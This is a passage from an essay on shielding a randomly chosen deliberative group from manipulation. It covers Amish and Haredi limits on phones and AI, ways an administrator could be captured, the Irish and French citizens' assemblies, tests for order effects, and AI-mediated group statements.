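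Hendel's reform would have let any adult keep a kosher number while switching to a smartphone or another company. The Times of Israel's *Despite Haredi ire, minister OKs full number mobility on kosher phone lines* reported that it would start after Passover in 2022, and a later announcement moved the date to 31 July. Black (2022), in *Haredi Society and the Internet*, writes that the reform would also have made the committee's decisions transparent, and that Haredi leaders called the reform "a more serious threat than the Holocaust".

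Hendel insisted, correctly, that nobody would have to change phones. The leaders' fear was that nobody could tell an approved phone from a smartphone once numbers moved freely, and that was also correct. A mother who wants her son to grow up among boys without smartphones has a real interest in knowing which families have them, because limiting only her own household is not enough. But the phone numbers she would use to find out also expose a neighbour who needs the internet for work, and put his children's schooling at risk. The leaders could defend a shared limit much more easily if families could break it without losing their school.

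The reform's supporters eventually lost, and according to JPPI's title, the High Court ended their hopes. But the dispute led to a competing approval committee. Haredim 10's *Rabbi Edelstein established an alternative body* reports that a senior rabbi set it up after concluding that the existing committee would not serve every community.

### Chatbots reach both communities

Lewis Wengerd, an Amish man in Ohio, needed to research an excavating machine. His church bans smartphones, so he called 1-800-CHATGPT on a flip phone and asked the AI system. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* takes the story from Erik German's report in *New York Magazine* on Holmes County, Ohio. Some districts replaced mobiles with cordless phones, which kept out texts and the internet, but this would not have stopped him. Those districts assumed that a voice on the line belonged to a person. An administrator of a protected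 environment who blocks video but allows telephone calls would make the same mistake.

Futurism's *Amish Romance* reports that Amish business owners in Holmes County also use chatbots for emails, contracts and spreadsheets. One of them, Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in metal fabrication, began by more or less testing the technology and came to think it could be good. In German's report, which QOSHE reposted as *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), Mary Ellen Wengerd describes a Valentine that her husband wrote with a chatbot's help. She noticed the help because the Valentine was too eloquent to be his.

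Trying a device before deciding whether to keep it assumes that the people trying it remain good judges of it. That assumption is safer for a chainsaw than for a chatbot, because someone who has asked a chatbot for advice every day for six months may judge it partly with opinions he got from it. The hundred participants could deal with this by keeping some members away from any new AI adviser and giving them a full say in the review.

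Haredi leaders have mostly chosen bans. In February 2026 senior rabbis of the Gur Hasidic dynasty forbade any interaction with AI systems, according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). They wrote that AI was more dangerous than the unfiltered internet because many people had found in it "a new, available and convenient friend", and warned that kosher phones were at risk too. The ban covers automated customer service, but Israel National News reports one exception, for supervised tools that only produce an output, such as a picture, with no open-ended exchange. This distinction between output and conversation fits the 2025 finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that conversation persuades more than a written message.

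The Karlin-Stolin Hasidim have adopted milder rules, which bar teenagers from using AI on their own and let adults use it briefly for specific, necessary information, according to Israel National News. Keene reported in the *Forward* that more than a dozen Haredi leaders met in Lakewood, New Jersey, on 4 January and planned a communal fast and technical steps against AI texting.

Haredi bans on AI may have come too late. Spiriton (2026) writes in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* that AI has already spread deep into Israel's most insular communities, and that the rabbis' campaign against it began weakly. Haredi leaders have spent years building filters, schools and social penalties to keep out unwanted influence. If they are struggling, an administrator with a few months to prepare a protected environment should expect some AI influence to get through.

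### What a protected environment can borrow

The Amish council is the easiest part to copy. The hundred participants could vote on their own limits every month, starting with strict ones and loosening them as small groups tried things out. They would be more likely to follow rules they had made themselves, and could drop any that blocked good arguments. Whoever set the agenda could still delay changes, as an Amish bishop can, so any ten participants should be able to force a vote.

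Participants also need to be able to leave without losing money or friends. But when leaving is easy, the economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the people who leave are often those whose complaints would have been most useful. Perhaps 15 per cent of each Amish generation leaves, probably including many of the people most inclined to question the Ordnung. Departures can also distort a group's results. Suppose 40 of the hundred participants favour a high discount rate and 15 of them quit in frustration. Support for a high rate among those who remain falls from 40 per cent to 29 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. The administrator should therefore record the answers of people who leave and publish them with the rest.

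The Amish can ask whether a telephone strengthens their community because they agree on what their community is for. That test would work badly for the hundred participants, who have met to work out what they value and so have no agreed standard. If they judged arguments the way an Amish district judges cars, they would reject any that disturbed them, including the right ones. The Amish record is good evidence that people can protect settled values for a long time, but only weak evidence about whether people under such limits would find better ones.

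Both groups also depend on a society that tolerates them. The Amish use outside hospitals and hire non-Amish drivers. Congress exempted them from Social Security in 1965, and *Yoder* protected their schooling. Kosher phones need contracts with mobile companies, and a government minister nearly changed the terms. A protected environment would need similar help from a government, which might withdraw it if the participants seemed likely to reach a conclusion that would be burdensome to act on.

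Finally, outsiders have had little reason to change Amish minds. Advertisers would like to sell them televisions, but nobody would make much money by persuading one Ohio district to reinterpret its Ordnung (church rules). The mining company, by contrast, has a great deal to gain from persuading the hundred participants. Amish limits on technology have held for a century mainly against convenience and fashion, and nobody knows how well they would hold against an opponent who studied each member and wrote to them every day.

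## Who would run the environment, and how it could be captured

The mining company could change the hundred participants' answer without writing to any of them, by influencing the administrator who applies the rules. The administrator makes decisions all year that affect what the group concludes, and most of these decisions look routine.

### What an administrator decides

The administrator admits the participants and chooses the evidence and speakers they hear. She sets how strict the filter is and how many messages may arrive in a week. She also decides when the process ends and on what terms someone may leave early. She could use any of these powers to bias the participants' conclusions without anyone making a false statement.

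Suppose the country splits evenly between people who lean towards a low discount rate and people who lean towards a high one. The administrator picks names at random and sends a letter asking people to "help protect future generations". The letter is accurate, but it appeals more to those who lean low. If 6 per cent of them accept and only 4 per cent of those who lean high do, a group of 100 will have about 60 people who lean low and 40 who lean high. A fair draw would produce at least 60 who lean low only about once in 35 tries. A letter about "what today's taxpayers can afford" might tilt the group the other way.

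Her power over the closing date is harder to notice. Suppose opinion in the group starts evenly split and then drifts at random as people read and talk. If the rules fix the closing date, the side she favours has a majority on that day half the time. If she may close a twelve-month process on any day in its last three months, she can stop as soon as her side is ahead, saying that the group has reached a view. While her side is behind, she can allow more time, citing the importance of the question. The chance that a random drift of this kind crosses the halfway line between months nine and twelve is (2/π) arccos √(9/12), or one third. Her side therefore wins whenever it leads at month nine and in a third of the cases where it trails, or two times in three overall.

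Participants would probably thank her for the extra time. Extensions can be honest, and the French and Irish assemblies described below both received extra sessions at their members' request. Fixing the end date in advance and letting only the participants extend it would remove most of this power.

### How capture happens

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A rule worth millions to a few firms may cost each member of the public very little. The firms therefore organise, and they reward helpful politicians with votes and money, while the public hardly notices. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938.

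The choice of discount rate can lead to the same behaviour. If a high rate saves the mining company £500 million and costs fifty million people £10 each, the company has a strong reason to seek the administrator's favour, while no individual has much reason to watch her. Even without a bribe, she could be swayed by the hope of a good job when the year is over.

Outside pressure can sway even an administrator who seeks no personal gain. A minister can hint at cuts to next year's budget, a newspaper can publish the names of the vetting staff, and a company can threaten to sue over every message they block. The easiest response is to let the company's messages through while still blocking people without lawyers, such as a retired teacher with an unusual argument.

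Staff who share one outlook can tilt the process even if nobody pressures them and they have nothing to gain. If 80 per cent of the people qualified to vet speakers lean towards a low rate, a randomly chosen panel of three has a 51 per cent chance of including nobody who leans the other way. That panel may sincerely find the arguments for a high rate less careful, and no colleague on it will disagree.

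The company that supplies the AI could have the most influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a contest have equally good systems, suppliers could tilt it by "deciding which positions their models will, and will not, argue for". Their experiments did not test this, but suppose the mining company and the foundation rent the same model, and its supplier has trained it not to argue that people in 2225 matter less than people today. The model will still argue for a positive discount rate on the ground that future people will be richer. But participants will never hear the strongest case that people in 2225 matter less, and they may conclude that nobody can defend that view.

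An administrator might also use that supplier's model to filter messages, tutor participants and summarise their views. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) examines tools that turn many people's opinions into a statement of what the group thinks. Some tools select statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. In newer ones, a language model writes several candidate statements, predicts how each person would rate them, and uses the predictions to pick one. Each method assumes something about what represents a group, and Revel and Pénigaud observe that designers rarely state these assumptions.

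The method used to summarise participants' views can matter as much as the views themselves. Suppose 55 of 100 participants favour a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, 20 favour 1 per cent and 25 favour 3 per cent. The median is 0.1 per cent, but the average is about 1 per cent, which gives distant deaths far less weight. Revel and Pénigaud think such tools can help a group understand itself, but they warn against using them to make binding decisions, as a government would if it based its plans on the summary.

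### What organisers did in Ireland and France

Governments have already convened groups quite similar to the hundred participants. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen members of the public meet over several weekends, hear from experts and vote on recommendations. The organisers usually choose the agenda and the speakers.

Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014, had 66 citizens and 33 politicians. According to openDemocracy, the government largely predetermined its eight topics. It left out abolishing the upper house of parliament, which it had already decided to propose. Dimitri Courant, a political scientist who interviewed members and organisers, reports in *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* that none of the eight topics was economic, although the country had just been through a financial crisis. After consulting the public,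 the convention chose two more topics itself, including economic, social and cultural rights. The government rejected both of the convention's recommendations on that subject.

The Citizens' Assembly that followed, from 2016 to 2018, had 99 members, none of them politicians. Parliament set all five topics, including abortion, and a group of expert advisers proposed the speakers and drafted the ballots. The chair, Mary Laffoy, was a Supreme Court judge. Courant, who attended every session, found that she left members little room to challenge the procedure, and that expert lectures often ran into the time for discussion. He had no complaint about how the organisers handled changes to the abortion ballot, but on climate change Laffoy and the advisers refused most of the changes members asked for. Laffoy also sometimes settled disagreements by listening for shouts of "no" instead of counting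 hands.

Carolan (2018), in *Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Abortion as a Model for Democratic Change?*, argues that decisions about how to frame an issue, what order to discuss it in and which experts to hear are never neutral. He thinks the assembly's preference for legal techniques and perspectives probably reflected its chair's background. Tom Arnold, who chaired the earlier convention, came from an international charity, and Courant thinks members had more freedom under him. For example, the government asked them to consider lowering the voting age to 17, and they voted for 16. The two bodies differed in other ways, so the chair's style may not explain the whole difference, but the comparison suggests that the choice of chair can matter a lot.

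Recruitment went wrong because of practical difficulties, not capture. In 2018 a check found that one of the polling company's recruiters had found seven replacement members by telephone through friends and family. The organisers removed them after one session. Carolan reports that the company struggled to find people willing to join and repeatedly asked to offer incentives so that it could recruit more than just people who enjoy political debate.

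The abortion vote gives little sign that organisers moved members far from public opinion. About 64 per cent of the assembly supported legalising abortion, as did 66 per cent of voters in the 2018 referendum, and Carolan notes that polls taken before the assembly met had shown comfortable majorities for repealing the constitutional ban. The hundred participants' answer, however, would not be put to a referendum.

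Complaints are not a reliable sign of capture either. When the assembly voted to replace the ban instead of simply repealing it, disappointed supporters of repeal complained about lobbying, the choice of experts and members' lack of understanding. Opponents of abortion dismissed the assembly's final recommendations as unrepresentative. Carolan suspects that people judge the fairness of such a process by its result.

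The French Citizens' Convention for Climate met from October 2019 to June 2020. The prime minister asked 150 citizens to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". He also named the two co-chairs of a governance committee, and the co-chairs appointed its other thirteen members. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) describes what a team of thirty researchers observed.

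The committee divided the work into housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and labour. All five concern how people use energy, so the convention largely left out how France produces it, including the role of nuclear power. The committee did not consistently explain how it chose speakers or distinguish academics from advocates. Speakers took turns and had no chance to challenge each other's evidence. In the final session, members voted on 150 measures grouped into 44 blocks, and they had learned the voting rules only a few hours earlier. They approved 43 blocks, nearly all with at least 85 per cent support. Giraudet and colleagues think that voting by block raised approval, because a member who disliked one measure had to reject everything grouped with it.

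The host institution also had something to gain. The convention met at the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, a consultative chamber that President Macron had talked of replacing. The members' final report included detailed proposals to strengthen the council, though these had little to do with emissions. The members may have sincerely liked the council, but a host is not neutral when its future depends on the group's success.

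Members sometimes resisted the organisers. In a survey at the first session, 72 of the 136 who answered supported a higher carbon tax. During the second session, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion among economists, saying they weren't there to make up for the government's failures, and the convention never took up the subject again. Members also voted against sending most of their measures to a referendum, although prominent organisers had encouraged it. Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the organisers strongly shaped the framework without taking away the members' freedom of choice.

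That seems fair for the measures members adopted, but less convincing for subjects that never came up. Of the 63 members who answered a survey near the end, only seven said the committee had proposed measures they hadn't thought of, but no member could list the subjects the committee had kept off the agenda. The carbon tax episode also shows that a few loud members can remove an option that about half the group supported, which organisers cannot do.

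Jean-Michel Fourniau, one of the study's thirty authors, sat on the governance committee. He argues in his account of it that anyone who wants to make citizens' assemblies permanent has to deal with the power of those who run them. Pech and Pisani-Ferry (2020), one of whom co-chaired the committee, warn in *Citizen’s Climate Convention* that later conventions could be distorted or reduced to communication tools.

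The hundred participants would probably face more determined attempts at capture than either assembly did. Politicians could ignore most of what the assemblies recommended, so a lobby that disliked a proposal could wait and fight it later. The French bill that followed the convention drew more than 7,000 proposed amendments in the National Assembly. If a government has promised to plan by the participants' answer, the mining company has to influence them before they give it.

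### Who should hold the powers

| Administrator | What it would do well | What it would be tempted to do |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Enforce limits on outsiders | Word the question so that the cheapest answer looks sensible |
| An AI company | Recognise AI persuasion | Keep its own conduct off the agenda and make its systems hard to do without |
| A university | Find speakers on many sides | Favour people who argue like academics, and avoid offending donors |
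| A religious body | Run long retreats | Treat doubt about its teachings as a fault in the process |
| An international body | Keep its distance from any one country's companies | Avoid any wording or speaker that a powerful member state dislikes |
| The participants | Notice rules that make reflection harder | Protect their early conclusions and push out awkward members |

The state is the obvious choice to run the environment because only a government can punish a company for breaking the rules. But the state also has a financial interest in what people conclude there. If they settled on a low discount rate, it would have to spend money now on future people, who cannot vote, so it has a reason to prefer a high one. The censors who suspended Copernicus's book and held back abolitionist mail were likewise protecting institutions they served.

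A university would probably be a fairer judge of arguments, but the foundation may pay for its professors. Some religious bodies have centuries of experience in helping people think quietly. They would do better on questions their teachings leave open, which may include the choice of a discount rate. An international body could resist a local mining company more easily than a small state could, but it would be a poor host for a question on which its largest funders disagree.

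Participants should arguably run the process themselves because they have to live with the rules. But the French members who argued against a referendum often said that the public would not be as enlightened as they had become. A group that governs itself for a year may come to see every outside critic as unenlightened. Self-government also leaves the group vulnerable to domination by its loudest members, as the carbon tax episode showed.

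The powers should be divided so that none of these candidates holds them all. A statistics office could draw the names, rival parties could choose the speakers, the law could fix the closing date, and a court could hear complaints from people who want to leave. The Irish assemblies split the work among a secretariat, a chair, a polling company, an expert group and others. But the politicians who set the topics also chose who would supervise the process, and that choice influenced which speakers members heard. Dividing the powers helps only if the people who hold one cannot appoint the people who hold the others.

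### What the safeguards miss

Choosing participants by lot stops an administrator from picking her friends, but it doesn't control who accepts the invitation. The French organisers started from 300,000 random telephone numbers, reached 11,400 people and picked 190 to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Members' general political views matched the public's fairly well, but they cared more about the environment and trusted other people more. Britain's climate assembly also balanced its members by their attitudes to climate change. That would correct the bias in who accepts, although someone still has to decide which attitudes to balance.

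Rotation limits what the company gains by winning over any one person. If the vetting staff change every month, the company has to influence twelve teams a year instead of one. But new staff depend on the permanent secretariat to tell them how things work, and a person who serves for a month has to think about her next job sooner. The French committee had fifteen permanent members and two seats for convention members, who changed at every session. The convention members could report what the committee was doing but had little time to learn how to change it.

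Letting rival parties choose speakers addresses the problem of a one-sided staff. The foundation and the mining company would each pick their strongest advocates and question the other's, which the French speakers could not do. But this leaves out any view that neither party wants participants to hear, such as that today's poor should come before both mining profits and distant generations. Participants should therefore choose some of the speakers themselves, and the organisers should have to honour their requests, as the French organisers did only in part.

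A published log of blocked messages, rejected speakers and rule changes would inform the company as well as the administrator's critics. If the company can read every day which arguments troubled the participants, it will write better ones. The French organisers kept the drafting of proposals confidential from the sixth session onwards to protect it from outside influence, but this also prevented outsiders from checking it. One compromise is to have inspectors read the full log during the year and publish it at the end, though the company would then have a reason to capture the inspectors too. The French convention had three guarantors to watch over its fairness, and Giraudet and colleagues saw one give members personal opinions on some measures. A log also records only the decisions that someone made, so it would omit any subject that nobody thought to raise.

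Free exit protects participants from an administrator who bullies them, and it denies her the control over people's lives that made the rabbinical phone committee so powerful. It does little against an administrator who is pleasant and slightly biased, because participants see no reason to leave. Only eight of the 178 people the French organisers called dropped out, which could mean that the convention was fair or that nobody noticed it was unfair.

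Running several environments under different administrators goes further than splitting one group into rooms, because no single administrator vets the speakers for everyone. The state, a university and an international body could each host a hundred people. The French convention cost €6.7 million over nine months, so three groups of a similar size might cost about €20 million, which is affordable for a decision that will guide a government's planning. But the groups would share any bias in the government's wording of the question, and any bias from a common AI supplier, so each should use a different supplier. If two groups settle on 0.2 per cent and the third on 2 per cent, the company may have captured either the third group or the other two.

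## Testing whether the conclusions are the participants' own

The government could not tell which group to trust by looking up the right discount rate, because moral questions have no answer key. No one can observe what the participants would conclude with unlimited information and time, either. Luskin, Sood and colleagues call this a person's "full-consideration" attitude in *Deliberative Distortions?*, and assume that it exists without claiming to know what it is.

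An administrator can still check whether the answer depends on things that should not matter. If two similar groups see the same evidence in a different order and settle on different rates, the order has probably affected at least one of them, and she can work this out without knowing which rate is right. An answer that stays the same is weaker evidence that the groups reached it themselves, because an administrator who told every group to say 1 per cent would also get the same result every time.

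### Five tests

The simplest test is to run the process again with a hundred new people from the same lottery, keeping the speakers, materials and rules the same. If the answer changes a good deal, it depended on who happened to come or who spoke up early.

A harder test is to give the same question to rival design teams. The foundation, the mining company and a university might each appoint a team, which would pick its own speakers, filter and timetable. A single lottery should assign participants to the teams, so that the groups differ only by chance when they start.

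The administrator can also vary the order of the materials. One group might start with the people who could be living beside leaking waste in 2225, and another with families today who cannot afford medicine, but both would see all the materials by the end.

She can test her own filter after everyone's final answer is recorded by showing a random half of the participants a sample of the messages she blocked, with replies attached. The other half would spend the same time on material they already know. If opinions change only among those who read the blocked messages, the filter blocked either something they needed or manipulation that works. To help tell which, she could then explain how the senders chose each message and ask whether participants are glad to have read it. With fifty people in each half, she would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of about 28 percentage points in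 support for a principle, and would probably miss much smaller ones, so she would do better to pool results from several groups.

Finally, the administrator can ask participants whether they endorse the process, before it starts and again when it ends. Approval at the end is weak evidence, because the process has changed them by then. Their answers beforehand matter more, especially if they also say then which kinds of influence they would resent. If a participant approves beforehand and objects afterwards, that is a serious warning, because she objects despite a year of the process's influence. The administrator could also show the transcripts to strangers with the final answer removed, since people tend to judge such a process by its result.

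| What the administrator changes or asks | What it may mean if the answer changes | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| New participants, same rules | The answer depended on chance | Any bias in the rules |
| Rival design teams | The organisers' choices shaped the answer | A bias that all the teams share |
| Order of materials | Early material counted for too much | Anything missing from every version |
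| Blocked messages shown afterwards | The filter kept out good arguments, or manipulation that works | Arguments that nobody sent |
| Approval before and after | People ended up somewhere they had not agreed to go | Persuasion that also changes what people approve of |

If the mining company had captured the vetting staff, repeating the process with new participants and a different order could still produce the same answer, because the staff would make the same choices each time. Rival teams would be much more likely to expose the company's influence, unless it had captured them too.

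### Order effects among philosophers

The argument that there may be no single fully informed self rests on how order could affect a perfect reasoner. There is also good evidence that order affects real ones. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) reports that the order of familiar moral puzzles influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

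Three years later, the same researchers tried to eliminate the effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Participants read versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar at the cost of one life, and rated the action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one version, the person flips a switch that sends the boxcar onto a track where it kills one man. In others, the person pushes a hiker into its path or drops someone there through a trapdoor.

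People who saw the switch case first rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average, while people who had already judged the pushing or dropping rated it 4.2. Only 24 per cent gave pushing and switching the same rating when the switch came first, compared with 45 per cent when the pushing came first. Philosophers were no less affected by the order than the other academics, even those who said they were experts on these problems or already had a stable opinion about them.

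The researchers told half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This group took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Wording had an even larger effect. In a second kind of puzzle, participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. The options were equivalent however they were described, but 79 per cent of the philosophers chose the risky one when the description gave the number who would die, and 32 per cent when it gave the number who would be saved.

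The hundred participants might be less affected by order than these philosophers, since they would have a year of study rather than a minute or two per puzzle and could go back over everything many times. But many of the philosophers had known the trolley problem for years, and order still affected their judgements. The better reason for optimism is that general principles may be steadier than judgements of single cases. In 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers who saw the cases in one order and 46 per cent who saw them in the other agreed that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. In 2015 this difference had disappeared, with figures of 59 and 62 per cent. However, the later study had too few people in the conditions closest to the original for a direct comparison, and its philosophers' views on a different principle, about harming someone face to face,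 did depend on which cases they had read. A discount rate is more like a principle than a case, so order might affect it less than these puzzles suggest.

Order effects are also not always mistakes. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may reasonably think harder about the switch case. People who saw the switch case first could not revise their rating after seeing the push. An administrator testing for order effects should therefore let participants change any earlier answer at the end, and count only the differences that remain.

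### The same poll eight times

The largest body of evidence on repeated deliberation comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, invite them to spend a few days discussing the subject in small groups and questioning experts, and then ask the same questions again. The aim is to learn what the public would think if it knew more and had thought harder. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes the first such poll, held in Manchester in April 1994. Interviewers questioned 869 people about crime, and 301 of them came for the weekend. The poll had no randomly assigned comparison group, so it is hard to be sure how much of any change came from the event.

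Electricity companies in Texas accidentally ran what amounts to a repeat test. Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003) report in *Listening to Customers* that eight companies held deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998, with roughly 175 to 250 customers at each. Each company insisted on its own event because none believed that results from another area would apply to its customers. Each also had its own advisory committee of interested groups, which approved the questionnaire, briefing materials and experts.

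Before the meetings, more than half of customers wanted their company to pursue renewable energy first. Afterwards that share had fallen in many of the polls, sometimes sharply, while the share who put saving energy first had risen in all eight. Lehr and colleagues think people realised that renewables could not meet the whole need and that saving energy was cheap. Participants' stated values, such as having enough electricity, changed much less than the options they chose. More than a year later, one company asked its participants about a wind farm that would add 25 to 50 cents to monthly bills, and they still supported paying more.

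This is encouraging, because the answers did not seem to depend on the speakers. But it is not quite a test with rival design teams, because the committees followed one method, three of the eight companies belonged to the same parent, and nobody set out to build a process that would give a different answer. The participants were also learning facts about costs, and people can converge on those because they are the same everywhere. The Texas polls are weaker evidence of whether eight groups would agree on how much weight to give a death in 2225.

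People who have hardly thought about a subject may also change their minds more easily. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, summarises an evaluation of a deliberative poll on airport expansion and on how towns should share revenue. Discussion changed people's opinions and made their preferences more consistent, particularly on the issue that fewer people had followed. Most of the hundred participants will never have considered a discount rate, so the process may strongly influence their answers, for better or worse.

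### Four teams and twelve groups

Suppose that four design teams each run three groups of 50 people, and that each participant then votes on the principle that a death in 2225 matters as much as a death today. Support comes out at 70, 68, 47 and 45 per cent. If 150 people answer independently and opinion is fairly evenly divided, chance alone gives their result a standard error of about 4 points:

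√(0.575 × 0.425 / 150) ≈ 0.04

Average support across the four teams was 0.575. If the teams' designs made no difference, results this far apart would come up less than once in a million tries, so design seems to matter a great deal.

That calculation treats the participants as 150 separate people, but they have spent months together. One persuasive member can win over thirty others, so a chance event such as her falling ill in the first week could change her group's result. If every group ended up unanimous, a team would have three independent results instead of 150, and support could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent.

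Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, the share of all the variation in people's answers that lies between groups rather than within them. For groups of *m* people, it multiplies the variance of the result by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 5.9 times as large. The standard error rises from 4 points to nearly 10, and 150 people provide about as much information as 25 independent ones. Results as far apart as the four teams' would then occur by chance about once in seven tries. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 13 points, and such results would occur by chance about twice in five tries.

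The study by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, which covers 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 people in 372 small groups, helps us guess a realistic value. Members moved closer together in 59.5 per cent of cases, where a case is one group's opinions on one issue. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation within a group fell by only 0.013 on average, although the average person's answer moved by about 0.2. For a group with a typical standard deviation of about 0.245, this removes about 10 per cent of the variance. If the overall spread of opinion stayed the same, that 10 per cent must have become differences between groups, which gives a correlation of about 0.1. The true figure could be lower, because people in all the groups may have moved in the same direction.

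Deliberative polls are also designed to keep this influence small. Organisers assign people to groups at random, discourage shows of hands, and never ask a group for a joint decision. Luskin and colleagues expect more convergence where a group has to agree. The hundred participants live together for a year and must give the government a single answer, so a correlation of 0.1 may be too low for this group. The Texas companies' stated margin of 6 to 7 points also makes too little allowance for influence, since it is roughly the margin for 175 to 250 people who never influence each other.

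A government cannot settle the matter from the four averages alone, but it might from the twelve group results. The team with 70 per cent support may have had groups at 68, 70 and 72, or at 40, 80 and 90. In the second case, the same design produced both strong support and clear rejection, so the gap between 70 and 45 is unsurprising. By the usual statistical test, the teams' results are evidence that design matters only if the standard deviation among groups under the same team is less than about 11 points. It would be about 7 if members voted independently, so members could influence one another only a little before it exceeded 11.

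Adding groups helps much more than enlarging them. If each team splits its 150 people into ten groups of fifteen, a within-group correlation of 0.1 gives a standard error of about 6 points instead of 10. But members of a small group may influence each other more strongly, which would reduce the gain.

Even if the difference between teams is real, it could have several causes. The two teams with high support may both have opened with testimony from people living near leaking waste, hired the same moderators, or finished in spring. Four teams are too few to tell these causes apart, so the next round should change one thing at a time.

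### When an AI system writes the group's statement

Groups can also agree because the same AI system summarised their views. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes the best-known such system, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and counts the predictions as if they were votes. Participants choose one of the leading statements and write criticisms, which the system uses to revise it.

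The study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the discussion than before. The researchers repeated the experiment with a sample chosen to represent the British population, and on some topics separate groups moved in similar directions.

The groups may have moved in similar ways because they were responding to good reasons, or because the system's wording leaned one way, since every group had the same mediator. The obvious check is to give the same opinions to mediators from competing companies and compare where the groups end up. High approval does not settle the question either, because the system picks each statement by predicting that members will like it. Their approval shows that the prediction was good, but they might have written something different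 themselves.

Later discussion has concentrated on such problems. The main concern in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the model that predicts people's rankings. If it misreads people who write in non-standard English, it in effect miscounts their votes. The essay also notes that after the round of criticism, the system gave minority views more weight than their numbers justified. *Computation and Deliberation*, a response in Communications of the ACM, accepts the results but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Revel and Pénigaud go further, arguing that a group's will has no form independent of the procedure used to find it, so such a summary should work like a compass, suggesting directions without fixing the route.

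If Revel and Pénigaud are right, the five tests cannot uncover an answer the participants already had. The tests would still show which parts of the answer came from the procedure, and a participant may well want to know that before she calls the answer her own. The 2024 system used a small model that was already dated. A stronger one would probably write statements people like better, which would make it harder to tell whether their agreement is their own.

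### Shared bias and real disagreement

Suppose instead that the four teams' results had been 70, 68, 71 and 69 per cent. The teams might have found what people would conclude on reflection, or they might share a mistake. Four teams of free Athenian citizens in Aristotle's time would probably have agreed about slavery, however often they redrew their samples or reordered their speeches. Design teams today could easily come from the same few universities, use AI tools from the same company, and leave out the same people. Choosing teams that disagree about the question helps, but it does nothing about an assumption that everyone in the country holds.

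Disagreement can also mislead. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) reports on three citizens' juries on windfarms in Scotland, run at the same time in a standard format. One jury met in a place with a windfarm, another where developers were planning one, and the third where there was none. Opinions changed in all three, mostly while jurors were hearing evidence, but how far and in which direction they changed depended on who was on the jury and where it met.

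When groups in different places reach different conclusions, the repeat test has not necessarily failed. Someone who lives beside a windfarm knows things about it that others don't, and may reasonably care about different things. Whether location should matter is itself partly a moral question. If a mining town and a coastal city settle on different discount rates, an administrator who calls the difference an error is deciding that one of them is wrong about its own values.

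Random assignment rules out this explanation for the four teams, so any remaining difference is due to the designs. Even then, the teams may not have manipulated anyone. One design may have brought out people's concern for today's poor and the other their concern for their descendants, and the participants may sincerely hold both. Their values would then leave the choice between the two answers open, and a third process would only add another way of making it.

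Suppose one design leads people to a discount rate of 0.2 per cent and the other to 2 per cent. A government that has promised to plan with a single rate still has to choose one. A death 200 years from now counts for 67 per cent of a death today at the lower rate and 2 per cent at the higher. Averaging the two rates gives 1.1 per cent, at which the future death counts for 11 per cent. Averaging the two weights gives 34 per cent. Both methods look like compromises, but the second values a distant life about three times as highly as the first.
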